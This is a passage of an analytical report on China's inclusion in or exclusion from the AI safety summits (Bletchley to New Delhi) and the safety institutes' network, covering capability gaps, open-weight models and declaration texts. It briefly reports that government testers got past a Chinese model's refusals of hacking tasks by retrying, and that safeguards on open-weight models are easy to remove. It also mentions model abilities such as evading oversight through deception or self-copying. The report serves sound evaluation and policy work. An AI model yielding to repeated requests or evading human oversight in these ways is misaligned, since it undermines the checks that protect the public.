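# Including or excluding China from AI safety summits and safety institute networks

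## What the summits and safety institutes are, and what taking part can mean

AI safety summits are international meetings where governments discuss the risks of advanced AI with companies and researchers, and issue joint statements. AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that study advanced AI models and test them for serious risks. Both date from November 2023, when the British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park and the British and American governments announced the first two institutes. China attended that summit and signed its declaration, but it has never belonged to the international network that ten such bodies formed a year later. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether it should join, and about how much difference its presence or absence has made.

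### Frontier AI and why its risks cross borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the governments at the first summit described two ways in which such models could do serious harm. People might deliberately misuse them, and the governments worried most about misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology, where a model might help someone break into computer systems or make a pathogen. A model might also act against the intentions of the people who run it, which researchers usually call loss of control.

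The signatories called many of these risks "inherently international in nature". Someone in one country can rent or download a model built in a second country and use it to attack a hospital network in a third, and an engineered disease would spread across borders as other diseases do. A government that tests its own developers strictly is therefore only partly protected as long as comparable models are available from other countries, which in practice mostly means the United States or China.

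### China's place in the field

China is the second AI power, after the United States. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one index, found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

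More recently, the American safety institute, now named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate a single ability score for each model and a single difficulty score for each task, assuming that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two. It then looked for the date at which American models had reached the Chinese model's level. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

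DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. Much of the difference between that estimate and CAISI's comes from the choice of benchmarks. On one public set of mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private software engineering test built by CAISI, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

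CAISI is not neutral, though. NIST, the US standards agency that houses it, describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI. I trust the eight-month figure more because other measurements are close to it.

The British institute reached a similar result on a narrower measure, skill at cyberattacks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind the best American ones, down from the six to ten months the institute had measured for similar models through most of 2025. The gap may since have stopped shrinking. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months and pointed to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's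 outputs.

Most of the evidence fits the view that China is some months behind the US in AI, though one prominent estimate puts the gap near zero. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model leading by just 2.7% in March 2026. That figure measures a difference in score, however, and even a small difference in score can take months to make up.

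How Chinese companies release their models matters as much as the lag. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers it learned in training, and so can run and test the model without the developer's help. The developer of a closed model keeps those numbers on its servers and sells access. Most leading American models are closed, while Chinese companies seek wide adoption of cheaper open ones, as ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

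Once a company has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, watch how people use them or ban a user. Safeguards built into the model are often easy to remove. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. The lag between closed and open models therefore also gives a very rough estimate of how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with abilities that only closed models have today. UK AISI warned that its results do not show whether open models will match the much larger jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

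China also has many AI developers, so an understanding with one or two of them would leave most uncovered. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies and a changing group of dozens in China.

### What summits do and what institutes do

A summit lasts a few days. The host government chooses the theme and the guests, and its diplomats spend the preceding weeks negotiating a statement that as many guests as possible will sign. Summits have no permanent staff to check whether the signatories keep to it.

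Institutes work all year and produce test results. The British and American governments founded theirs, UK AISI and CAISI, to gain the technical capacity to evaluate leading models themselves, as TIME reported when the institutes' network first met. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The two institutes told the model to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform against well-protected companies, but it suggests that the model could break into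 a small, badly defended one if given a first foothold.

The main dates are these:

- 1–2 November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom.
- 21–22 May 2024: AI Seoul Summit, South Korea.
- 21 November 2024: nine countries and the European Union launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco.
- 10–11 February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris.
- December 2025: the network's members rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.
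- February 2026: AI Impact Summit, New Delhi.

The Network, as this report calls it under both its names, sits between the two kinds of body. Its members are institutes, which its founding mission statement describes as technical organisations (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They compare methods and try to agree on how to run a sound evaluation. They completed their first guidance document on this in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

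### Four degrees of participation

People who argue over whether China is "in" or "out" often mean different things. Taking part can mean attending a meeting, signing a text, belonging to a body, or getting access to models and test methods.

A government that attends a summit can hear others' views and present its own without committing to anything. If it also signs the summit declaration, other governments can later quote the text back to it, though each signatory decides how to act on the declaration. Members of a safety institute network meet between summits, draft common guidance and influence what the network works on next.

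Access is the most sensitive of the four. Testers use elicitation, meaning techniques that draw out a model's full capabilities, and for closed models they may need the developer's cooperation. In the Kimi K3 test, the institutes ran the American comparison models without system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. Test methods can be sensitive too. Questions that test whether a model can help build a biological weapon also show what a weapon-builder needs to know, and any that leak into training data are no longer useful as tests. Canada's institute, in a piece summarised by UK AISI, argued for as much openness as possible but would withhold biological, chemical and cyber datasets and details of how testers defeat safeguards.

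A country can attend a summit and sign its statement without becoming a member of the Network, as China's case shows. At Bletchley Park, China signed a text that included a promise to support "an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) recounts that when the Network began work a year later, China was not among its ten members. China therefore also lacked any access that members might arrange among themselves.

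Access can also come without any of the other three. CAISI did not need an agreement with Beijing to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, because it ran the published weights on rented cloud hardware. Chinese testers cannot do the same with a closed American model, and Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict use of their products in China. Membership does not guarantee access either. Only two of the Network's ten members took part in running the Kimi K3 test, and in early 2026 the members still listed what evaluators should share as an open question in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

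### One Chinese word for safety and security

A shared text is less useful if its central word means different things to the people who sign it. English speakers usually distinguish safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns protection against an adversary. Mandarin has one common word for both, *anquan* (安全). The word also appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, calls it loaded because a balance between development and *anquan* is among Xi Jinping's core messages. Chinese policy thinking about AI and *anquan* predates the summits; a government think tank published a framework on it in 2018.

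The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". If a Chinese official proposes cooperation on AI *anquan*, a British counterpart who hears "safety" will expect to discuss testing and loss of control. The official may mean that, the protection of Chinese networks against foreign attack, or both. Likewise, an English promise about "safety", once translated into Chinese, can also cover defence against foreign adversaries.

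Translators handle this in different ways. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a newsletter translation of a Chinese think tank's report, prints both English words with a slash between them. The English version of a pledge by Chinese AI developers uses "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw that pledge as a sign of "surprising consensus" between leading developers in the two countries. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) welcomed the search for common ground but warned against overlooking how differently China views AI and its strategic importance. The wording of the pledge cannot settle that disagreement, and evidence of which tests the companies run would do more to help settle it.

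English usage has shifted too. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the American institute and the Network later dropped "safety" from theirs. Also in February 2025, Chinese and American experts held the twelfth round of an unofficial dialogue on AI and international security in Munich. According to *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and exchanged definitions for nine of them.

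## China's invitation to Bletchley Park and the declaration it signed

On 19 September 2023 James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, confirmed that the government had invited China to the Bletchley Park summit, which was six weeks away. Westminster was in a row over spying, after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher earlier that year on suspicion of spying for Beijing, which he denied. Some Conservative MPs wanted the government to formally label China a "threat", HuffPost UK reported, but Prime Minister Rishi Sunak would only call it an "epoch-defining challenge".

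Cleverly justified the invitation by saying that Britain could not protect its public from AI's risks "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". He presented it as part of Britain's existing policy of protecting its institutions, aligning with partners and engaging with Beijing where that served the national interest. At the end of August, he had become the first foreign secretary to visit China in five years (Hughes, *China invited to Rishi Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*, 2023).

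A week before the summit, Sunak made the argument more fully in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said that countries did not yet have the shared understanding of AI's risks that they needed to work together on them. He concluded that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage every leading AI power. The argument rests on China's AI capability, since a plan without the second AI power would miss a large part of the problem, and it does not assume that China is trustworthy.

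Ministers never planned to open every session to China. Chancellor Jeremy Hunt said it would attend only some parts of the summit, according to POLITICO's *U.K. Chancellor Jeremy Hunt defends China's invitation to AI summit*, which also reported that the United States and other allies had hesitated over the invitation. Chinese state media objected to the limits on China's attendance. China Daily did so in the headline of *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), and Cui Hongjian of Beijing Foreign Studies University told Global Times that China might refuse to come if Britain announced a "discriminative restriction".

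On 17 October, the US government tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. China had already accepted the invitation, but Sunak said on 26 October that he could not be certain its representatives would attend.

### The case against inviting China

On the day of Sunak's speech, his predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes her letter at length. Her argument rested on what China wants from AI and whether it keeps its word. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom Beijing had sanctioned, added that engagement makes Britain look weak.

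Truss wrote that Beijing sees AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security". There is good evidence for this in Henshall's *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023), where Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, said that China does cutting-edge research on computer vision and uses it for surveillance at home. Ministers did not dispute this. Hunt said that British officials would be open about practices they found unacceptable. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, argued that obvious differences with less liberal countries should not rule out talking to them, according to a Financial Times story carried by Today in the Markets.

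That reply is persuasive for the risks Sunak cared most about. A government that uses AI to watch its own citizens can still want to stop terrorists from using it to make a pathogen. The reply is less persuasive for anyone who counts state surveillance among the main harms of AI, because China was unlikely to negotiate seriously about surveillance.

Truss's second premise was that no reasonable person would expect China to abide by anything the summit agreed, "given their cavalier attitude to international law". Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, expressed a milder form of this worry to Henshall. He said American diplomats try to keep shared problems such as climate change, space debris and biological risks separate from the rivalry between the two countries, but find that China subordinates them to it. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative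 countered that Washington and Moscow cooperated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while their relations were bad. The comparison is limited because that treaty obliges most of its members to accept inspections, and nobody proposed inspections at Bletchley.

The second premise matters less when an agreement imposes few duties, because a signatory then has little to break, but its signature is also worth less. Truss's critics could not easily claim both that the Declaration was harmless because it bound nobody and that China's signature was a large concession.

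She also cited the government's 2020 decision to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from British 5G networks. The parallel is weak for a conference, where delegates can attend and speak but get no lasting access to anything. It is much stronger for the testing of unreleased AI models, from which the government did exclude China.

Duncan Smith thought China should stay away because it was not part of the "free world". He said that engaging with Beijing "only makes us look weak", and that the government's stance "smells of appeasement". Bob Seely, a Conservative MP, had pushed for a tougher policy on China, but he called the invitation broadly good news in Forrest and Devlin's *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (2023). He accepted the risk that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing", but did not want to shut it out before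 the conversation had begun. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told UKTN (2023) that he would be much more concerned by China's absence than its presence.

Two days before the summit, *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023), from the London think tank Chatham House, advised the government to "play the long game" by continuing to engage China cautiously while working to persuade doubters at home and among Britain's allies. The paper acknowledged that Britain and its allies had blamed Chinese state-backed actors for the 2021 hack of Microsoft Exchange, and that British strategy documents described China as a systemic challenge. But it argued that China had strong AI capabilities and detailed AI regulations, and that China's attendance would add weight to a summit that several G7 leaders were expected to miss.

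The most practical objections to inviting China came from people who did not oppose it in principle. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, from the British research organisation GovAI, reported that a group discussing the summit had not fully agreed on inviting China. China's presence might make other participants less keen to come, create more disagreement and discourage frank discussion of some topics. GovAI suggested that side meetings among fewer countries would partly solve these problems, and the British government did something very similar.

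### What happened on the two days

China sent Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology. On 1 November he shared the stage at the opening plenary with Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, also attended. Its newsletter *AI Safety in China #4* lists the other Chinese participants as representatives of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba and Tencent.

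Wu called for stronger management of technological risks, for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have more say in how the world governs AI. He offered more dialogue on AI safety "with all sides". Much of this came from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had announced on 18 October, the day after the new American chip rules. The initiative also supports a UN-based institution for governing AI and a testing system based on risk levels.

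Wu also defended the open release of AI models and said that all nations have the right to develop and use AI. Drexel took the second remark as an allusion to the chip restrictions.

All of the first day was open to China. Roundtables covered misuse of frontier models, loss of control and the effects of AI on society, and then what companies, governments and scientists should each do about them. The governments published the Bletchley Declaration the same day, and China was among the signatories.

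Accounts conflict over whether China attended the summit's second day, 2 November. Before the summit, Forrest and Devlin reported that Chinese officials would take part only on the first day. During the summit, a Reuters story carried by Rappler stated that China was absent on the second day and had not put its name to an agreement on testing AI models. A day later, the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended the second day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) noted that he had appeared in neither the official handshakes nor the group photograph, and that a British spokesperson declined to comment on who had attended.

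Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, told MPs on 8 November that the second day had two tracks (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Sunak chaired one for "like-minded" countries and companies, which dealt with security cooperation and testing. Michelle Donelan, the science secretary, chaired the other and invited ministers from all 28 countries. China took part in Donelan's track, whose main product was an agreement to commission a scientific report on frontier AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

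Clifford's assurance that the plan had not changed deserves some caution, because he had an interest in making the summit look well planned. But his account fits the other evidence. The Chinese ministry had independently said that Wu was in the building, and Dowden had said on the first day that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. Even the report by Forrest and Devlin had described two strands for the second day, with Sunak meeting a small group while Donelan led the ministers. Journalists seem to have treated Sunak's session as if it were the whole day, and the government's silence added to the confusion.

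The government's reasons for saying so little are less certain. Reuters mentioned speculation that Britain wanted to show a united front and that protocol played a part, because Wu was junior to the others at Sunak's table, who included the American vice-president and the president of the European Commission.

### What the Declaration commits its signatories to

The UK government lists 28 countries and the European Union as the original parties to the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed on a description of frontier AI, which Clifford said had been contentious beforehand. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with some narrower systems that could cause similar harm. The threshold rises as the technology improves, but it isn't defined by a number, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, so each government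 can decide which models qualify.

The signatories also recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Two weeks earlier, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) had reported that Sunak was pressing governments to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm". China and the United States had not previously signed a shared statement on frontier AI and its dangers, so the sentence on catastrophic harm is probably the most valuable in the declaration.

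The declaration's promises are much less substantial. The governments resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation. Their agenda was to identify risks of shared concern and build a common scientific understanding of them, while each government developed its own policies in response. Those policies might include tests, evaluation methods, more openness from companies and more expertise inside government. The declaration says twice that approaches may differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and it uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times.

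The signatories set no deadline for any policy, created no body to review progress, and did not require governments to report to each other on what they had done. A government could therefore sign the declaration and comply with it without changing anything at home. The signatories said developers of the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans. They looked forward to meeting again in 2024, which is the only date in the text.

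The declaration omits some subjects that matter especially for China. The signatories agreed that the protection of human rights and privacy "needs to be addressed", but the words "surveillance" and "military" do not appear. They also took no position on the open release of models, which Wu had defended that morning. Clifford told MPs that open-source models were among the hardest subjects in the negotiations and at the roundtables. Supporters of open release pointed to transparency and the danger of leaving AI to a few American companies, while opponents objected that it is irreversible. The lack of a position on open release matters more now than it did in 2023 because leading Chinese companies now release their models openly.

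The Declaration also has passages on the digital divide and helping developing countries build AI capacity, which closely match Wu's speech and Xi's initiative. Whether China got them included is unknown. Clifford would not discuss the negotiations, and Brazil, India, Kenya and other signatories had their own reasons to want them.

Of the declaration's promises, the one to support an "internationally inclusive" research network later mattered most to arguments about excluding China. The network is to encompass and complement "multilateral, plurilateral and bilateral collaboration", where plurilateral means among a limited group of countries. A group of ten institutes, or an agreement between two, can therefore count as part of the network, and no signatory gained a right to join any particular body. Someone who thinks China should have a seat can fairly appeal to the word "inclusive", but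 cannot show that China's absence breaks the agreement.

### The testing paper China did not join

The session that Sunak chaired on 2 November produced a separate document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Ten countries took part: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. So did the European Union and the main Western developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit but are not listed as participants in the session.

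Sunak had complained in his October speech that only developers were testing new models, and said they should not be "marking their own homework". At Bletchley the participating governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models built in their countries, before and after release, for dangers to national security, public safety and society. They planned to invest in their own testers, second staff to one another, and develop shared methods and eventually standards. They also planned to share results with other countries where a model would be on sale, if they could do so securely. The companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

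The agreement is much more specific than the Declaration. It names the companies, describes a task and sets a target for the new British institute, which was to have its tests ready for models due out in 2024. But it is no more binding, since most of its provisions are things the governments "will plan to" do. When Matt Rodda, a Labour MP, asked in Parliament what would happen if a company stopped cooperating, Donelan called the agreement "monumental" and argued against legislating too early, but named no mechanism for dealing with such a company (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023).

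The Chinese ministry declined to say why it had not backed the testing proposal, and some reports suggested a disagreement. Clifford denied this, saying the organisers had decided early on not to discuss the proposal with China. He said Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad and Western ones did not serve customers in China, so the two groups operated in "two separate universes". He also thought the tests were intrusive enough to require shared values and a history of security cooperation.

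The argument about separate markets no longer holds, because Chinese open-weight models have since spread. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP on the committee, remarked at the time that the situation could change. The argument about security cooperation is still as strong, because testing for national security risks draws on secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which governments share only with close allies.

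Clifford did not think China was neglecting the problem. He told MPs that its existing rules for AI were "much more stringent" than any in the West, partly because the state censors speech and so has to control what models produce. He doubted that Chinese models would ever come under the same testing regime as Western ones, but hoped the standards might converge.

### What the invitation gained and cost in the short run

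In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that some people had argued against inviting China and others had said China would never sign, and that "both were wrong". China's signature refuted the second group, but it did not answer Truss, who had predicted that China would break its promises, because nobody could check that within a day. The following week, Donelan told Parliament that China had also agreed to keep collaborating in the long term. China had agreed to this in writing, but the text left each country free to decide what collaboration meant.

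The clearest gain from China's participation was a broader Declaration. The G7 had announced its own code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October, so another statement by the same allies would have added little. India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia also signed, so the Declaration would have been broader than the G7 even without China, but it would have lacked the only country besides the United States with many developers near the frontier. Trager, in comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), credited Britain with creating a continuing forum for broad engagement instead of copying the G7. China also agreed to nominate an expert to advise on Bengio's report, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the summit partly led to a later Chinese counterpart to the safety institutes.

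Drexel thought that people who saw the two powers coming together at Bletchley would "miss the forest for the trees". He said the United States had declared something close to economic war on Chinese AI and had escalated it two weeks before the summit. He also raised the possibility that taking part in safety talks simply gave Beijing time to develop its own AI. Nothing that happened at the two-day summit rules that out. But if China did gain time, the other side gave up little, because the talks did not require the United States to relax its chip controls or the companies to delay their testing.

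The problems GovAI had feared were small. Every G7 government signed the Declaration and backed the testing paper, so China's presence did not drive away Britain's closest partners. The allies could still talk frankly in a separate session, which Wu did not attend. Seely's worry that China would learn what others were doing applies mainly to that session.

China's participation may have made the Declaration less substantive. Clifford said that the organisers "obviously had to keep the declaration relatively high-level" just after mentioning their differences with China. But the allies' own testing paper, which China did not help write, also lacked duties and checks. In November 2023 most of these governments, including Britain's, did not want binding rules on frontier AI. Sunak had said as a "point of principle" that Britain would not rush to regulate. A declaration without China could have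 been blunter about surveillance and human rights, but it would probably still have been voluntary.

Britain gained more than it lost by inviting China. It had to deal with a quarrel inside the governing party and some confusion over Wu's whereabouts, but it got the first joint statement on frontier risks that both the United States and China had signed. A year later, Carnegie Endowment (2024) called the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

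## China at the later summits: Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

China sent delegates to all three summits after Bletchley Park. It signed the main statements in Paris and New Delhi, but not the Seoul ministerial statement, which covers dangerous AI capabilities in the most detail. Over the same period, catastrophic risk disappeared from the summit texts. From the signatures alone, a reader could suspect that governments drop the subject when they want China to sign.

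### Seoul, May 2024

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit and kept the two-part structure of the first. Sunak and the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a leaders' session by video on 21 May, and ministers met in person the next day. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *The AI Seoul Summit* that the hosts invited China only to the ministers' meeting. Landi (2024) also noted China's absence from the video session in *Safety institutes to form ‘international network’ to boost AI research and tests*.

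The leaders of ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration and a statement of intent on safety science that led to the Network. The same ten countries had joined Sunak's session on testing at Bletchley.

China did take part on 22 May. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says that Chinese officials, academics, civil society groups and companies attended in person, and that China joined the discussions on AI safety. The participant list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) includes the Chinese Academy of Science, Concordia AI and Tencent, but gives no names or ranks for the government delegates.

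Official records indicate that China did not sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement, although the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada wrote that Chinese representatives did. China is missing from the British list of signatories, which has 27 countries and the EU, and from the full text in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China among the participants but not among the adopters. The foundation may have confused the statement with a separate pledge by companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

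China was the only one of the 20 participating governments on Britain's list that did not sign. Eight governments that were not on the list also signed.

The ministers' statement was not binding, but it went further than the Bletchley Declaration by describing which abilities would make a model dangerous. They wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks become severe and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. They also recognised a growing role for governments in promoting outside evaluation of frontier models, and planned to share test datasets through their safety institutes "as appropriate".

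China's reasons for not endorsing the statement are unclear. One possible reason is that the statement relied heavily on safety institutes, and China did not yet have one. Beijing may also have been reluctant to endorse outside evaluation using methods that would come largely from a group it did not belong to. The references to human rights are a less likely obstacle, since China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which also mentioned human rights.

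### Paris, February 2025

CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended the Paris summit, compared with a cap of 100 people at Bletchley. The Washington Examiner's *JD Vance praises AI as 'most promising' technology seen 'in generations'* reports that China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing. He was considerably more senior than the vice-minister China had sent to Bletchley.

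The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission as signatories. China is on the list, but the United States and the United Kingdom are not. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, are also missing.

The signatories set out to narrow digital divides, avoid market concentration, support jobs and make AI environmentally sustainable. They wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and praised the two earlier summits, but said nothing about the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. The word "risks" appears once, in a sentence about the integrity of information. The signatories also named the 2025 World AI Conference, China's annual event in Shanghai, as one of the places to follow up on their work.

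The United States did not explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reported that the American government objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the diversity explanation widespread speculation. That explanation fits the general position of the Trump administration, which had been in office for three weeks.

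Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*. He also warned that buying cheap technology from authoritarian states would mean "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", as quoted by DW. He could give this warning about Chinese products without excluding China from the summit.

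Britain's stated objection was almost the opposite. The minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote to a fellow peer that the government agreed with much of the declaration and had signed other Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. But it thought the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Downing Street had given the same explanation on the day and, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), denied any link to the American decision.

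Britain had a diplomatic interest in staying close to the new administration, so the denial is weak evidence. The complaint about security is still believable, because the statement contained little on the subject and Britain had promoted security at two summits. Neither government cited China's signature as a reason for not signing.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in a developing country. Chen Jiachang, vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation and spoke at the plenary on 19 February. He promoted Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and offered support for AI development in poorer countries, according to I-AIIG (2026). I-AIIG is an institute at Tsinghua University and sent two of its researchers to take part in the summit.

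*Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes a smaller Chinese presence than in Paris, with fewer speeches and announcements. It suggests that Chinese New Year, which fell in the same week, may be one reason.

China, the United States and the United Kingdom all endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers. Fortune (2026) counted 88 endorsers when the declaration came out, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, on an Indian government information site, gives 91. The totals probably differ because some governments joined late.

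The declaration was easy to endorse. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and its endorsers mostly "take note of" or "recognize" platforms, playbooks and principles for spreading AI more widely. The section on "Secure and Trusted AI" supports technical solutions and voluntary measures led by industry. The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier".

| Summit | China's attendance | Main text | China | United States | United Kingdom |
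|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Vice-minister; not in Sunak's session | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, leaders, May 2024 | Not represented | Seoul Declaration | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, ministers, May 2024 | Government delegates, rank unclear | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| Paris, February 2025 | Vice-premier | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
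| New Delhi, February 2026 | Vice-minister | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* reports that the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. The Swiss theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists the priorities as using AI for prosperity and progress and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". That would put safety back on the official agenda, alongside economic opportunity.

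The Swiss office lists the intended participants only in general terms, as governments, international organisations, companies, academics and civil society. China will probably attend, since it has gone to every summit so far and has good relations with the host. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, met Xi in Beijing on 30 October 2026. People's Daily's *Xi meets president of Swiss Confederation* (2026) presents trade as the main subject of that meeting.

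### Why the summits changed the subject

Between Bletchley and New Delhi, governments added access, development and economic opportunity to the summit agenda and stopped writing about catastrophic risk. Adding those topics did not require dropping catastrophic risk. In Seoul, ministers adopted a statement that included long passages on innovation and inclusivity as well as warnings about weapons and loss of human oversight.

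AI developers had not become less worried about how fast the technology was moving, so that does not explain why governments dropped the subject either. In New Delhi, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested that early forms of superintelligence could be "a couple of years away", IAPS reports.

#### China

China plausibly contributed to the summits' shift away from severe risks. It declined to sign the most specific statement on those risks but signed the two that barely address them. The newer agenda also suits Beijing. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented New Delhi as a chance for developing countries to end the "algorithm hegemony of Silicon Valley". China also had at least some part in the drafting at New Delhi, where Liang Zheng of I-AIIG sat on the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents.

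But China had already signed the warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so governments did not have to avoid the subject to get its signature. The leaders' declaration in Seoul is even stronger evidence, because China had no part in that session. The ten countries and the EU still called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and did not repeat the Bletchley language on catastrophe. They left the detail on severe risks to the ministers' meeting the next day, which China attended.

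China was also not among the governments that promised at Seoul to work out risk thresholds before the Paris summit. The Paris statement did not include any thresholds, so the United States, Britain, France and the other Seoul signatories had failed to carry out their own plan.

China's behaviour at the later summits does not look like a campaign against safety either. It used the Paris summit to launch CnAISDA, its counterpart to a safety institute. In New Delhi, Wang Jingyu, the other I-AIIG researcher, attended an official side event on the science of frontier AI safety. These were small steps, and they do not show what Chinese negotiators asked for in private, but a government trying to remove safety from the summits would have had little reason to take them.

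#### The hosts

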